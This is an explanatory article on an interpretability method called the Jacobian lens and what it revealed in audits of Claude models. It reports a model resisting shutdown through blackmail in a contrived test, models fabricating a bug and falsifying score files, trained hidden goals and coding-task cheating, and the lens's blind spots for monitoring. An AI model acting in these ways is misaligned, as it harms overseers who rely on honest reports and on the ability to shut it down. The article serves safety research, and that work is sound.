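By July 2026, Anthropic had a simpler tool, which Gurnee and colleagues call the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It takes a model's activations at some point in a text and returns a list of words that those activations make the model more likely to say, either immediately or later.

The researchers measure this by nudging the activations at one layer and seeing how the model's final vectors change. A table of these effects is called a Jacobian. They calculate it for many positions in 1,000 texts and take the average:

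$$J_{\ell} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the vector for token $t$ at layer $\ell$, and $t'$ is that token or a later one. To read an activation vector, they multiply it by $J_{\ell}$ and use the model's last step to turn the result into a score for every token in its vocabulary.

The averaging separates a general tendency to say a word from an effect that occurs in only one context. In an invented example, a nudge in one direction raises the score for "spider" by 4, 0 and 2 in three texts, averaging 2. A nudge in another direction raises it by 6 in the first text and lowers it by 3 in each of the others, averaging zero, so only the first direction counts towards "spider" in the lens.

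Gurnee and colleagues were looking for something like the global workspace, which some neuroscientists propose is a shared channel that many parts of the brain can read. According to the theory, people can report and reason about information once it enters this channel. They call the corresponding part of a model's activations the J-space. It accounts for less than a tenth of the activity at any layer, but the model seems to depend on it for some kinds of reasoning.

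Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test in which Claude was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" appeared in the lens although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. When they deleted the most active J-space patterns throughout a text, Claude still wrote fluently and classified sentiment about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

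These interventions are better evidence than a list of plausible words because they show that the model uses what the lens finds. They also show that the lens is limited, since the model can do a great deal without the part of its activity that the lens reads.

### What the lens found in Claude

The researchers applied the J-lens to cases from Anthropic's audits, including a contrived test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 can blackmail an executive who plans to shut it down. As the model read about the executive's affair, the lens showed "leverage" and the beginning of "blackmail". It had already shown "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, before the model had written anything.

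Gurnee and colleagues then removed the directions for about 30 words related to tests and fiction. In ordinary runs, the model's output had described the situation as a test 71 per cent of the time and never included a blackmail attempt. With the directions removed, it described the situation as a test 3 per cent of the time and included a blackmail attempt in 13 of 180 runs, or about 7 per cent. Lindsey's team had already got a similar result by steering the same model.

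Nanda reviewed the study in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). He thought this result might be partly an effect of wording, because removing those directions makes the model less likely to write words such as "fictional", and what it writes affects what it does next. He still expected some real effect, because the model never attempted blackmail in the ordinary runs, including about 52 where it did not mention a test. In most of the altered runs, the model still refused on ethical grounds, so its good behaviour did not depend only on recognising the test.

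During an audit of Claude Opus 4.5, the model chose to search for recent interpretability research, and an auditing agent returned invented results alleging that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored these and reported invented progress instead. Over the search results, the lens showed words including "fake", "injection" and "fraud". The model had apparently taken the results for a prompt injection, an attempt to manipulate it through text it reads.

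Nanda was very impressed, because he would not have thought of that explanation from the transcript. The response alone could suggest that the model was hiding bad news about Anthropic. The lens did not prove the other explanation, but it gave investigators a good reason to test it.

The cases from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release are less clear successes. In one, the model failed to find a bug in an operating system's code and decided to insert one that it could pretend to have found. The lens showed "panic" when the model switched to this plan and "fake" on the word "add". In another, the model had to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead, and the lens showed "manipulation" as it wrote the false figures. The lens may help to distinguish deliberate deception from a mistake, but an auditor who read the transcripts could already see that the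 model had fabricated a bug and edited the scores. These cases do not show that the lens would have changed a decision about releasing the model.

Gurnee and colleagues also returned to the model with the hidden goal and looked at the 25 highest-ranked words just as it began to answer. "Reward" and "bias" appeared even on questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", and neither appeared in a version of the model without the goal. They found neither word with the logit lens, an older method that doesn't correct for differences between layers.

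This makes it more plausible that a successful audit could start from a few active concepts. But Gurnee and colleagues already knew the goal when they chose to count those two words. An investigator who didn't know it would have to pick them out of a list dominated by ordinary words such as "assistant" and "prompt", then work out which biases the model was trying to satisfy. Nanda was again very impressed, but warned that training a model to have a fault may make it think about that fault all the time. A goal that developed without such training might leave fewer traces.

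He was less impressed by a test on a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, because he thought such a general change was probably easy to detect. On ordinary coding requests, the lens showed "fake", "secretly" and similar words at the start of the model's answers. These words appeared once the model had been trained on synthetic documents about cheating, before reinforcement learning rewarded it for cheating. On prompts without code, the lens showed nothing unusual.

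### What it can miss

The most serious limitation is that a model could carry out a harmful behaviour without any suspicious word appearing in the lens, if that behaviour had become automatic. According to the study, Claude can continue a Spanish passage without using the J-space pattern for "Spanish", because writing in Spanish is automatic. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a harmful behaviour might become automatic too if training reinforced it often enough.

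The lens is also limited to concepts named by a single token. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and some plans may have no short name. The lens produces a list of words, which doesn't show how the concepts relate. For example, "threat" could refer to something the model plans to do or something it has just read about. The readings are mostly meaningless in roughly the first third of the layers, and the researchers sometimes could not make sense of them even in later layers.

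Nanda and two junior researchers tried the method on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They reproduced the results on concepts shared between languages but not those on poetry or arithmetic, perhaps because Qwen is weaker or because they made mistakes. In questions that require an intermediate fact, such as the country champagne comes from, they could change the answer by replacing the country. But replacing the answer itself always worked at least as well, so the result did not show that Qwen was reasoning in two steps.

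They also found that Qwen's single tokens for Chinese phrases meaning "what does this mean" appeared in the lens after ambiguous text, such as a line that might belong to a poem. When the researchers suppressed these tokens, Qwen was less likely to recognise puns and rhymes. Nanda suspects that English-speaking models have similar concepts but no single token through which the lens could show them.

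Overall, he judged the J-lens clearly useful for suggesting explanations and less useful for confirming them. He expected many false positives and wanted someone to measure how many. Anthropic gave several tools to an AI agent that audits other models, and he thought the J-lens did moderately better than SAEs in some settings. It did much worse at detecting reward hacking, in which a model exploits faults in how its work is scored. He was not certain that the answers used to judge the tools were correct.

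On this evidence, Anthropic has not shown that it can meet Amodei's target. The J-lens can reveal things that a transcript does not, but it has blind spots and its error rates are unknown. Its developers "do not feel comfortable" claiming that monitoring the J-space would be enough to catch every sophisticated plan. An alarming reading is still a reason to investigate further, since little is lost if it proves false, but an unremarkable reading does not prove that a model is safe.

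### Whether Anthropic's goal has changed

Greenblatt complains that the field may have quietly dropped the 2019 hope of turning whole models into readable code. Amodei's essay gives this some support. It begins with a scan that would "fully reveal the inner workings" of a model, but its target for 2027 is much less ambitious: to detect most problems. Amodei does not discuss the difference, and a reader could easily take the second goal for a step towards the first.

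The accusation is less fair to Anthropic's technical papers. Ameisen and colleagues still describe their work as reverse engineering, but they also say that their circuits are only partial descriptions and give examples where the method is useless. When Anthropic announced the results, it also said that the method reveals only part of what happens in the model. Olah had always ranked auditing first among the uses of interpretability, so Anthropic's main purpose has changed much less than its view of how much of a model it must explain.

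Anthropic's researchers have defended their approach mainly on methodological grounds. Marks disputed what Google DeepMind's probing tests showed. Lindsey, who worked on both circuit tracing and the J-lens, finds measurable tasks useful mainly at the end of a project. Neither was responding to Greenblatt's complaint that the field had lowered its ambitions.

The J-lens study fits Lindsey's description. It started from a theory about the human brain, and the researchers tried the lens on safety problems after finding the J-space. Google DeepMind's team would normally start with the safety problem. The study is a good argument for letting some researchers follow their curiosity, although Anthropic has the resources for more of this than most groups.

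Anthropic's tools have become simpler and its uses of them more practical. Circuit tracing requires a transcoder with up to 30 million features and a lot of work to interpret each graph. The J-lens needs one matrix for each layer, and people can read the output directly. Nanda's group built a J-lens from only 25 texts. Building one from four texts for a much larger open model, with 397 billion parameters, took about an hour on eight specialised chips.

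The researchers have also begun to use what they learned to train models. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks with a question such as what the most honest thing to do would be. They trained it to answer with ethical principles, but not on how to finish the tasks. Afterwards the model behaved better even when nobody interrupted it, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its J-space. When the researchers removed the directions for 63 of these words, the model's score on a deception test rose from 0.05 to 0.23, which undid part of the improvement.

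This kind of training could conflict with monitoring, as McGrath's plans at Goodfire might. Once training has filled a model's J-space with ethical words, finding "honest" there is weaker evidence that the model is being honest. Gurnee and colleagues do not yet know how widely the technique works.

Anthropic has therefore become more pragmatic in how it uses interpretability, but it has not adopted Google DeepMind's rule that a project should start from a measurable problem. This difference matters less once a tool exists. For example, Nanda, whose team had given up on complete reverse-engineering seven months earlier, thought the J-lens was worth building for Gemini.
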